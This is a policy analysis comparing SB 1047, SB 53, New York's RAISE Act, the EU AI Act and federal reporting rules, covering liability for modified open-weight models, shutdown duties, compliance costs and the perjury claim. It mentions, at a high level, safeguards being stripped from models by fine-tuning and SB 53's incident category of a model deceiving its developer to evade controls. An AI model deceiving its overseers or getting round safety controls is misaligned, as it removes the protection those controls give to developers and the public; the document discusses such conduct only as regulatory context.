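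Critics also said that developers could not know what the law expected. Reason magazine complained that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which safeguards would avoid liability. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "an unsolved technical challenge" and said that the necessary standards and tests were badly underdeveloped. Wiener had already replied to Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, on 11 August. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he cited draft federal guidance on misuse and the safety commitments that large developers had made in Seoul, and said that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law.

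Ng worried that a developer might adopt safeguards that seemed reasonable, and that a jury might decide years later, when opinions had changed, that they were not. Under negligence law, jurors must judge what was reasonable at the time, but they find that hard when they know the outcome. The final bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so even a developer that did well on each could lose.

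In May, Wiener (2024) had offered more reassurance, writing in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that a developer whose tests showed no extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". The bill then had an exemption that worked roughly this way, but legislators removed it in June, and the final text contained no equivalent.

The comparison with similar developers could have been a particular problem for an open developer. In 2024, most companies close to the bill's compute threshold kept their best models on their own servers, so their protocols could rely on monitoring customers and closing accounts. Meta could have matched their testing, but it could not have applied those protections to models whose weights it had released. A sensible court would have allowed for the difference, though nothing in the bill required it to.

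Even so, some precautions before release could work. A developer can pay experts to strip out a model's safeguards and test what it can then do, offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons from the training data of small models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, though they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. EleutherAI, which had joined Mozilla in asking Wiener to change the bill, helped do the research.

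Some models would still have failed. If a model could help ordinary people make a biological weapon, and nobody could remove that ability, a developer might lawfully have offered the model under close monitoring but not as a download. The rule was the same for open and closed developers, as thezvi noted, but it would have stopped open releases more often. Wiener more or less accepted this in his May letter, which promised to protect open sourcing "in the vast majority of cases".

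This is hard to call a drafting error, because a law that let anyone publish such a model would have missed its main purpose. A stronger objection is that nervous companies would also withhold safe models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported this fear about Meta. Meta and the AI Alliance both opposed the bill.

### Why not just blame the user?

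Many opponents wanted to put responsibility on whoever misused the model. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April to punishing developers for failing to foresee and block "any conceivably harmful use of their models by others". Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said on the firm's podcast, a16z, that legal risk would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed". He wanted regulators to focus on high-risk applications and malicious users. In an August letter, his firm pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

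Those laws would still have applied to the attacker. But few criminals could pay for $500 million of damage, and some would be dead or out of reach. Ordinary law often holds two people responsible for the same injury, one for committing a crime and another for carelessly making it easy. CalChamber's phrase also overstated the later text, under which a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable for a use nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

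### How much of the liability was new?

Wiener usually replied that AI developers already faced lawsuits. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he called liability under SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than under existing law. Anyone injured by a model of any size can sue its developer for negligence, whereas only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, and only over a few very large models.

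To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a defendant may be liable even when another person's crime led to the injury, if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. That description would fit fairly well a company that published a model after learning that it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

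Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability for software is limited because contracts govern most software use. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 decision in which California's Supreme Court restricted negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. The case has little to do with mass casualties, because the victims of a chemical attack have no contract with the developer and suffer physical injuries.

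The firm would have done better to cite a 2019 decision by the same court about a gas leak near Los Angeles. The court held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, even though they had no contract with the gas company. In a cyberattack on a power grid, shops and factories might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in trade without any damage to their property. SB 1047 used the terms "damage" and "monetary damages" without mentioning this limit, so it might have covered losses that negligence law does not.

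Legal scholars give each side some support. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, concluded that existing law already creates significant legal risk for careless developers, but that much remains uncertain about how courts would apply it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that ordinary negligence law would do enough, partly because victims would struggle to identify the precaution a developer should have taken. He favoured strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful. Wiener wrote in May that he had rejected this kind of automatic liability.

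The bill would have changed the law in four main ways.

- **Duty.** Courts often hesitate to make one person responsible for controlling another. SB 1047 would have settled that developers of covered models had to take care over derivatives.
- **Timing.** A negligence suit for damages normally follows an injury. The bill banned a risky release outright, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. Calvin stressed that California courts could already issue injunctions against conduct that threatened irreparable injury.
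- **Penalties.** The state could have collected a share of training costs in addition to damages.
- **Evidence.** Developers had to write down their tests and safety plans, which would have given a court much more to examine.

Wiener's comparison also left out how the two kinds of law would have worked together. SB 1047 explicitly kept other legal duties in place, so victims could have sued for negligence while the attorney general sued under the bill. The bill might also have made negligence suits easier to win, because section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets a court presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The bill's own liability was narrow, as Wiener said, but it would have added to a developer's existing exposure.

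### A released model and a stripped copy

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in March 2026 a company openly released a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A stranger downloads it and removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. He uses the copy to plan a series of attacks on a regional power grid, which cause $800 million in damage. The attorney general sues the company.

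The model is clearly covered. Its training cost about $278 million, at $2 per chip-hour on the chip assumed earlier. The stranger's fine-tuning used 2.4 × 10^19 operations and cost about $33. He would have needed more than a million times as much compute to become its developer.

The company's lawyers probably couldn't protect it by citing the gap in the final text, which, read literally, left cheaply fine-tuned copies out of the definition of a derivative. The stranger's copy would become a derivative if he combined it with other software, and the attorney general could also argue that releasing the original model materially enabled the attack. Oddly, the gap would not arise if the stranger had edited the weights directly without training on new data, because the bill did not count that as fine-tuning.

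The court would then ask whether the copy gave the attacker precise instructions that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere. Calvin wrote that the bill said "ordinary" so that scattered expert knowledge would not count as public. Instructions available from another model might count as public, because the bill excluded information available from sources "other than a covered model". Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably trained with too little compute to be covered. If anyone could have obtained the same instructions from Kimi K3, the company would have a strong defence from that model's release in July 2026 onward.

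The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's actions. If he already had the skill and used the model mainly to save time, the developer would argue that it had not materially enabled the harm.

Most of the trial would probably be about reasonable care. The bill required the company's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests dealt with later modifications. If the company tested the model only with its safeguards working, it would probably lose, because removing them is the most obvious thing that someone might do to an open model. Its position would be much better if it had hired security experts to strip the safeguards, found that the model helped them no more than existing tools did, and published the results before release. It could then show that it had looked for the danger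 sensibly, even though the attack still happened.

The attorney general would also have to link the violation to the damage before collecting a penalty. A late filing, for example, would break the law but would not cause an attack on a power grid. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $28 million, or 10% of the training cost. Damages could be far larger, although the final text did not say whose losses they would cover. An injunction could make the company remove the weights from its website, but no court could retrieve copies already downloaded.

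### The "kill switch", draft by draft

Wiener's opponents also said that SB 1047 required a "kill switch", which a developer of open models could not provide for copies on other people's computers. The bill's term was "full shutdown", and its meaning changed three times.

| Draft in 2024 | What the developer had to be able to stop | Copies on strangers' computers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Included, read literally |
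| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Mostly excluded |
| Committee amendments, later in June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives controlled by a developer | Disputed |
| Final text, August | Training, and models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded |

The spring text gave critics the most reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which the bill defined to include any individual or company. Under that wording, the original developer had to be able to stop a copy on a student's laptop. In his letter of 20 May, Wiener wrote that the requirement applied only to models in the original developer's possession and that he had deliberately written it that way. He may well have intended this, but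 the text did not include that limit until 5 June.

The June revision limited the duty to copies held by the original developer or by companies running large computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Ordinary open-source licences fit that description because anyone can accept them. The exception was clumsily worded, and CalChamber found it "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

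The Assembly committee created a new problem later that month when it tried to simplify the definition. Its text included derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but listed "a covered model" without that condition. Andreessen Horowitz concluded in August that the duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", which was a fair reading of the clause by itself.

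But another definition in the same bill counted an *unmodified copy* of a covered model as a derivative. A stranger's download was therefore a derivative even if unmodified, and the shutdown duty covered derivatives only if the developer still controlled them. In its letter, the firm quoted a different line of that definition and did not address this one. The committee had also said plainly that its amendments were meant to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, and that the shutdown capability could be built into the hardware instead of the model. A court would probably have agreed with Wiener, but a company deciding that July whether to publish weights had reason to want clearer wording.

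Wiener conceded little to his critics on this point. He told them on 1 July that a recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear", and wrote to Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was "clear" about open-sourced models. Later that month, legislators settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models. On 23 August, Brooks correctly described the shutdown problem as one from earlier drafts.

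Andreessen Horowitz also argued that developers would have to put a kill switch in every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. By then the bill defined covered models by compute and cost, and a company planning to spend $100 million would certainly have estimated both in advance. The firm feared that hackers would exploit the switch. The bill allowed developers to comply by being able to turn off their own machines, so they did not have to build a secret command into the weights, where that risk would be serious.

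The firm had better grounds for warning that startups could lose a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. The June text specifically allowed courts to order a shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The August amendments removed the mention of both remedies but kept the courts' general power to issue injunctions. A startup using a model on the developer's servers could therefore still have lost access, but one that had downloaded the weights could have kept running its copy unless its own use was unlawful.

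Cloud companies operating large clusters had a separate duty to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. This could have affected a company running an open model on an enormous scale, but not a startup renting a few servers.

### Liability under the other rules

None of the other frontier AI rules created comparable liability for modified copies of released models. Biden's executive order neither required developers to take reasonable care over derivatives nor let anyone sue when a copy caused harm. Brooks, a critic of regulation, wrote that the order and the EU AI Act did not regulate how developers distribute their models.

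SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, among other duties. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised to test its models with their safeguards removed, and then did not, could face a penalty. But SB 53 does not ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, require a shutdown capability, or make a developer pay damages because someone misused a modified copy. Injured people can still sue for negligence.

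The first version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also addressed the open-source objection by making a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's own actions were a substantial factor, it could reasonably have foreseen the other person's conduct, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The 2026 amendment dropped the ban when it rewrote the law along the lines of SB 53.

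The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not make the original provider liable for damage done by someone else's modified copy. The heavier duties for systemic-risk models apply whether or not the provider releases the weights, so a company planning to publish such a model has to think about misuse in advance, much as it would have under SB 1047. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to do so or restrict the model's sale, but the Act gives victims no claim for damages.

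In Europe, a separate Product Liability Directive lets victims of defective software claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as its manufacturer.

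## Reporting duties, their cost and the prison claim

All the frontier AI rules require developers to produce documents and show them to somebody. The rules differ in how much developers must write, how often, and the consequences if they don't. Critics said this paperwork would ruin small companies, and the claim that developers could go to jail came from one particular form.

| Rule | What the developer writes, publishes or files | When | Maximum penalty |
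|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training plans, security of weights, results of safety tests | One survey in January 2024; quarterly under a proposed rule | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilfully refusing to answer |
| SB 1047, final text | Safety protocol, outside audit, signed statement of compliance, incident reports | Protocol before training; audit and statement every year; incidents within 72 hours | 10% of training cost, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
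| SB 53, all frontier developers | Short report on each new model, incident reports | At release; incidents within 15 days | None named in the act |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework reviewed yearly; summaries at release and, for internal use, every three months | $1 million per violation |
| Amended RAISE Act, all frontier developers | Same as SB 53 | At release; incidents within 72 hours | None named in the act |
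| Amended RAISE Act, large frontier developers | Same as SB 53, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Statement renewed every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Before release, with later updates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Also notification, evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Notification within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | Same |

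### The federal reports

Biden's order required companies to report on three subjects. The first was what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected that process from attack. The second was who held the model weights and how those were secured. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the order's text in the Federal Register required companies to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

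That section did not let the Commerce Department stop a training run or block a release, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and published the model the next day.

Commerce collected the first reports through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. Its legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government demand information about industries important to national defence. The rule it proposed that September, set out in the Federal Register (2024), would have turned the survey into a routine:

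1. Each quarter, a company would email Commerce if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. Commerce would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
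4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven further quarters before it could stop writing.

The last step would have kept a company reporting for almost two years after a single large training run, but a company whose plans had not changed could send a simple notice. Commerce promised to treat the answers as confidential.

The rule defined companies to include universities, research centres and other nonprofit groups, so an open-source collective above the threshold would also have had to report. Commerce had no lighter procedure for such groups and did not expect to find any at that scale.

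### Turning 333 hours into money

Commerce estimated that the new survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. It thought "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. The familiar figure of 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of one person's time, assumes 15 companies, the top of that range. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

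The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) divided Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 and replied that the result, 333 hours, "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited industry experience and the complexity of the questions but gave no figure of its own. It wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. CCIA represents large technology companies with combined revenue of about $250 billion, and it had an obvious interest in fewer reports. It may still have been right, since a single answer about cybersecurity could need engineers, security staff, lawyers and a senior executive to agree on the wording. Commerce did not explain how it had reached its estimate.

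The dollar cost depends on who does the work. An employee might cost $100 an hour including overheads, or about $200,000 a year, and an outside lawyer $500 an hour. Both rates are assumptions, and senior staff at the leading laboratories cost far more than $100. To allow generously for CCIA's complaint, we can also assume that Commerce's estimate was too low by a factor of ten.

| Hours a year | Cost at $100 to $500 an hour | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $2 million seed round |
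|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | $33,300 to $166,500 | 0.03% to 0.17% | 1.7% to 8.3% |
| 3,330 | $333,000 to $1.67 million | 0.3% to 1.7% | 17% to 83% |

The last column shows why the complaint about paperwork sounded plausible to founders. Completing a form costs a small company almost as much as a large one, and 3,330 hours of lawyers' time would use up most of a $2 million seed round. A seed round is a startup's first substantial investment, and $2 million is a fairly ordinary amount.

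But a company with a $2 million seed round could not have reached the reporting threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, on the chip assumed earlier, the whole round buys about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, a seventieth of the threshold. The threshold for clusters was also out of reach. A cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second needs about 100,000 H100 chips, which $2 million would rent for ten hours.

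Commerce relied on the same reasoning in its finding on small businesses. Federal agencies must analyse how a proposed rule would affect small firms unless they certify that it will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of them. Commerce described a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. It certified the rule, writing that every company above the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company, and therefore did not estimate what a report would cost a small firm.

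The finding was sound for 2024, when, according to Commerce, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It was weaker as a forecast, because Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow and said only that later updates to the thresholds "may limit" the growth. CCIA made no argument about small companies in its letter.

### SB 1047's protocol, audit and statement

The final text of SB 1047 required much more work than the federal survey. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, how it would handle later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The bill required the developer to publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the attorney general, and give the attorney general access to the full version on request. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and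 publish any material change within 30 days.

From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. This was one of the few duties that grew heavier as the bill moved through the legislature. The mid-2024 draft, California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, would have started audits in 2028. The developer would have had to publish a redacted audit report. It would also have had to file a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year while the model remained in use.

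The duty to report incidents was broad and applied even if nobody had been hurt. A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general if, for example, somebody stole a covered model's weights or the model did something no user had requested, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A company would have needed people who could recognise such an event and report it within that time, even over a weekend.

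However, the large fines in the table applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. If a developer merely filed its audit late, the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply and pay the state's legal costs, but could not have collected 10% of the training cost. Auditors faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for a set of related ones, and would presumably have charged more to cover that risk.

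Critics could also fairly have made more of the fees in the June draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the new Frontier Model Division was to charge developers for submitting their certifications, and the fees had to cover its operating costs. With only a handful of companies covered, each might have paid a substantial part of the division's budget. Legislators removed the division and its fees in August.

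Suppose the audit, the protocol and the lawyers had together cost $1 million a year. That is 1% of the computing cost of the cheapest newly trained model the bill could cover. It is 2.4% of the computing cost of the cheapest covered fine-tune, which would have been about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company with one large model and no revenue would have noticed the expense, but it would hardly have ruined one that had just spent $42 million on computing.

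### Filing in California and New York

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires much less of a frontier developer below its revenue threshold. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish seven pieces of information: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output the model produces, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies put all of this on a product page anyway. The developer must also tell its safety staff about their right to report dangers, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so.

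A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is much narrower than SB 1047's. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. An incident can count without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In most years, a small frontier developer would probably have nothing to report.

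Large frontier developers have substantial reporting duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they use outside evaluators, and how they protect unreleased weights. Their report on each new model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

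The act's fine applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek it. In September 2025 legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A smaller developer that ignores its duties still breaks the law. The attorney general might use California's general unfair competition statute, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a safety employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

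New York's final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of this, and a company can usually reuse its Californian documents. Four differences matter for cost:

- The deadline for incidents is 72 hours instead of 15 days, for small frontier developers as well as large ones.
- Large developers must describe their frameworks "in detail", and the state has to agree to any alternative schedule for the three-monthly summaries.
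- Large developers file a disclosure statement that names their contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
- Large developers share the cost of the new office that enforces the law.

The last of these may cost more than all the writing. If the office employed 20 people at $200,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, and eight companies sharing that equally would pay $500,000 each. This is about 0.1% of sales for a company just over the revenue threshold, and smaller frontier developers pay nothing.

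New York's statute sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, so a court could impose much less. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) wrongly says that fines start at that amount. It correctly says that failing to file the disclosure statement can cost $1,000 a day. It also points to a less predictable expense, since New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules "as needed", a power that no Californian agency has under SB 53.

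Neither state kept SB 1047's compulsory audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of New York's bill included one.

### Europe's documentation and the Code of Practice

Europe's reporting duties apply to much smaller developers, because they start at about 10^23 training operations. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give part of it to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes respecting publishers' machine-readable opt-outs, and publish a summary of its training material. Certain open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties.

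Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets its duties, but companies that do not sign must show this another way and can expect more questions.

Two of the code's three chapters apply to all general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form covering details such as a model's size, design, data sources, training compute and energy use. The copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The Commission supplies a separate template for the public summary of training data, with slightly easier requirements for small companies. A large provider lists the top 10% of the web domains it collected data from, ranked by amount of content, while a small or medium-sized one lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever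 is fewer.

The third chapter, on safety and security, applies to systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a framework, as in California, and reports each model's risks to the Commission before putting the model on the market. The report covers loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, as did much smaller firms such as France's Pleias. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

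A rough calculation suggests that cost is a more serious issue in Europe than in the United States. Training a model with 10^23 operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or $139,000 at $2 an hour. If preparing the European documents took 333 hours at $100 an hour, it would add 24% to that cost. For the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $1 million to train, it would add 3.3%. Commerce's 333-hour estimate was for a different set of questions, and a startup with good records could probably complete the European forms faster. Still, a developer just above the general-purpose threshold has a more reasonable complaint about fixed costs than one just above 10^26, who has no reasonable complaint.

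The maximum fine is also high for small firms because it is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A startup with a turnover of €1 million could in theory be fined 15 times that amount. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a penalty anywhere near that level for an incomplete form is very unlikely.

### Cost estimates and published documents

The best-known estimates of the EU AI Act's cost do not measure these duties. Both concern uses such as hiring software, under a draft that had no chapter on general-purpose models. In a 2021 study for the Commission, researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated compliance costs by listing tasks and pricing the time they would take. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used that work to predict a total cost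 of €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small business deploying a high-risk system. The Brussels researchers replied that the Center had treated costs for high-risk systems as though they applied far more widely.

California's fiscal analyses don't help either, because they estimate what a bill will cost the state, not the companies it regulates. An estimate for SB 53 therefore has to start from the tasks it requires. Suppose a smaller frontier developer spends 50 hours reporting on a model, notifying staff and writing a procedure for incidents. This would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour, or $25,000 if lawyers did all of it at $500 an hour. Computing for the model would have cost about $139 million.

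A large developer might spend 1,000 hours a year on its framework, 200 on each of four model reports and 100 on each of four summaries for the state. That makes 2,200 hours, or $220,000 to $1.1 million, which is at most 0.22% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. These hours are guesses, but the true figures would have to be many times higher to threaten such a company.

They also leave out model testing, the most expensive part. SB 53 sets no minimum for testing, but a company that promises certain tests in its framework has to run them. How much of that cost comes from the law depends on what testing the company would have done anyway.

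Documents from before SB 53 took effect suggest that developers would often have done a good deal of this reporting anyway. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a report on the models' behaviour and safety tests, ran to about 120 pages in May 2025. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a month earlier, was about six pages long. SB 53 did not require either company to publish anything at the time. A system card or model card now counts as a transparency report under the act if it contains the required information, so Anthropic mainly had to check for gaps, while a company used to publishing six pages may have had more to add.

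Anthropic published a separate framework for the Californian law in December 2025, although it had been publishing a voluntary safety policy since 2023. The new document still added to its costs, because lawyers review a promise much more carefully once breaking it can bring a fine. In Europe, the summary of training data that Thinking Machines published with Inkling in July 2026 shows that a startup can have its documents ready on the day of release. But Thinking Machines has raised far more than $2 million, so it is a poor guide to how much the same work would burden a company with ten employees.

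A startup that has to hire outside lawyers would be at the upper end of these ranges. But the hourly rate hardly matters under the American rules, because a startup that trains below 10^26 operations files nothing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and one that trains above it has already paid thousands of times more for the training run than the filing costs.

### Could developers go to jail?

The prison claim came from a perjury clause in California's SB 1047. A draft from the spring of 2024 required most developers of covered models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill. Developers could avoid this requirement through the limited duty exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The June amendments removed the exemption but kept the perjury clause. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification, which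 went to the Frontier Model Division.

Y Combinator's letter turned this into a warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The letter was part of a wider campaign. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. It also noted that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI, so they were not speaking only for small companies.

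Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false. Incorrect predictions about a model's performance therefore do not count, as Wiener pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Three cases show how the June text would have worked:

- A company tests its model carefully and finds nothing alarming, and an officer certifies this. A year later, a criminal finds a way to use the model in an attack. The officer has failed to anticipate misuse, but has not committed perjury.
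- The company's own testers report that the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The officer certifies that the tests found no such ability. This is a lie about a material fact, and the officer could go to prison.
- The company runs no tests at all, and the officer certifies flatly that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

The third case is harder. Under Section 125 of California's Penal Code, stating something without qualification when you do not know it to be true is equivalent to stating something you know to be false. But under the state's standard jury instructions, a person who actually believed the statement, even mistakenly, is not guilty. An officer who presented a guess as fact would therefore have taken some risk. One who wrote "our tests found no evidence of this ability, and we consider the risk low" would have been safe, as long as that was true.

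This matters because some of what officers had to certify was a forecast, which nobody can know to be true in the way they can know an existing fact. The June text called for "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might reasonably cause, and for an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them.

Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, had objected to the earlier version on similar grounds. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports his view that developers could not say, before training a model, whether it would have hazardous capabilities. He was right about the limits of the science, but a developer that was unsure did not have to claim the exemption. The draft also excused good-faith errors about the exemption if the developer reported them and stopped using the model until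 it complied.

Andrew Ng objected in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that officers would have to swear to compliance with requirements that even experts could not interpret. An honest misreading of an unclear law is not a knowing lie. Still, few executives would sign the certification without internal memos and a lawyer's opinion, and some might have delayed a release to get them. The perjury clause would therefore probably have raised the cost of compliance even if no prosecutor ever used it.

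Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, defended the prison claim more directly. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* correctly quotes the perjury clause and correctly notes that the crime carries up to four years in prison. The group also suggests that an AI company might face a perjury investigation if a criminal wrote his own malicious code and used AI only for an innocent-looking email. This example is much weaker, because the email would not make anything in the company's certification false, let alone knowingly false.

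Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It also mentions the fear that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. That fear was reasonable, since an investigation can do a lot of damage without a conviction, but it is very different from the claim that developers could be jailed for failing to predict what a stranger will do.

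Legislators dropped the perjury clause in August. Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. The California Legislature's final text still required a senior officer's signature, but on a "statement of compliance" that did not mention perjury. The officer now had to provide "an assessment of" the nature and magnitude of critical harms, rather than the nature and magnitude themselves. These changes largely met the complaint about swearing to forecasts. Brookings doubted that replacing the criminal penalty would make much practical difference, because perjury convictions are so rare.

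SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no perjury clause or prison term. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking this rule.

The federal reporting requirement caused much less alarm, although it carried a possible prison sentence. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully refuses to answer a mandatory survey can be imprisoned for up to a year. That penalty applied to the survey Commerce sent in January 2024, five months before Y Combinator's letter. Like perjury, the offence required a deliberate act, so an honest answer that later proved wrong would not have been a crime.

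## Provisions written specially for open models

A small open developer is most likely to have paperwork of its own in Europe, where a model counts as general-purpose at only about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The EU AI Act gives open developers a partial exemption, which none of the American rules offers, but some of the best-known models that people call open do not qualify.

### How the EU exemption works

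Article 53(2) of the Act contains the main exemption, and Article 54(6) extends it to one more duty. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, left the first of these alone, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A developer has to meet four conditions:

1. The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
2. The developer publishes the weights, information about the model's architecture, and information about how to use it.
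3. The developer does not charge for the model or make money from access to it in some other way.
4. The model does not pose systemic risk.

The European Commission (2025) interprets the first condition strictly in its guidelines. A licence may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms, but otherwise it must generally leave them free to use the model for any purpose. A developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups.

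In Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), researchers from the company, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation expect common software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT to qualify. A licence with a long list of forbidden uses is less certain to qualify.

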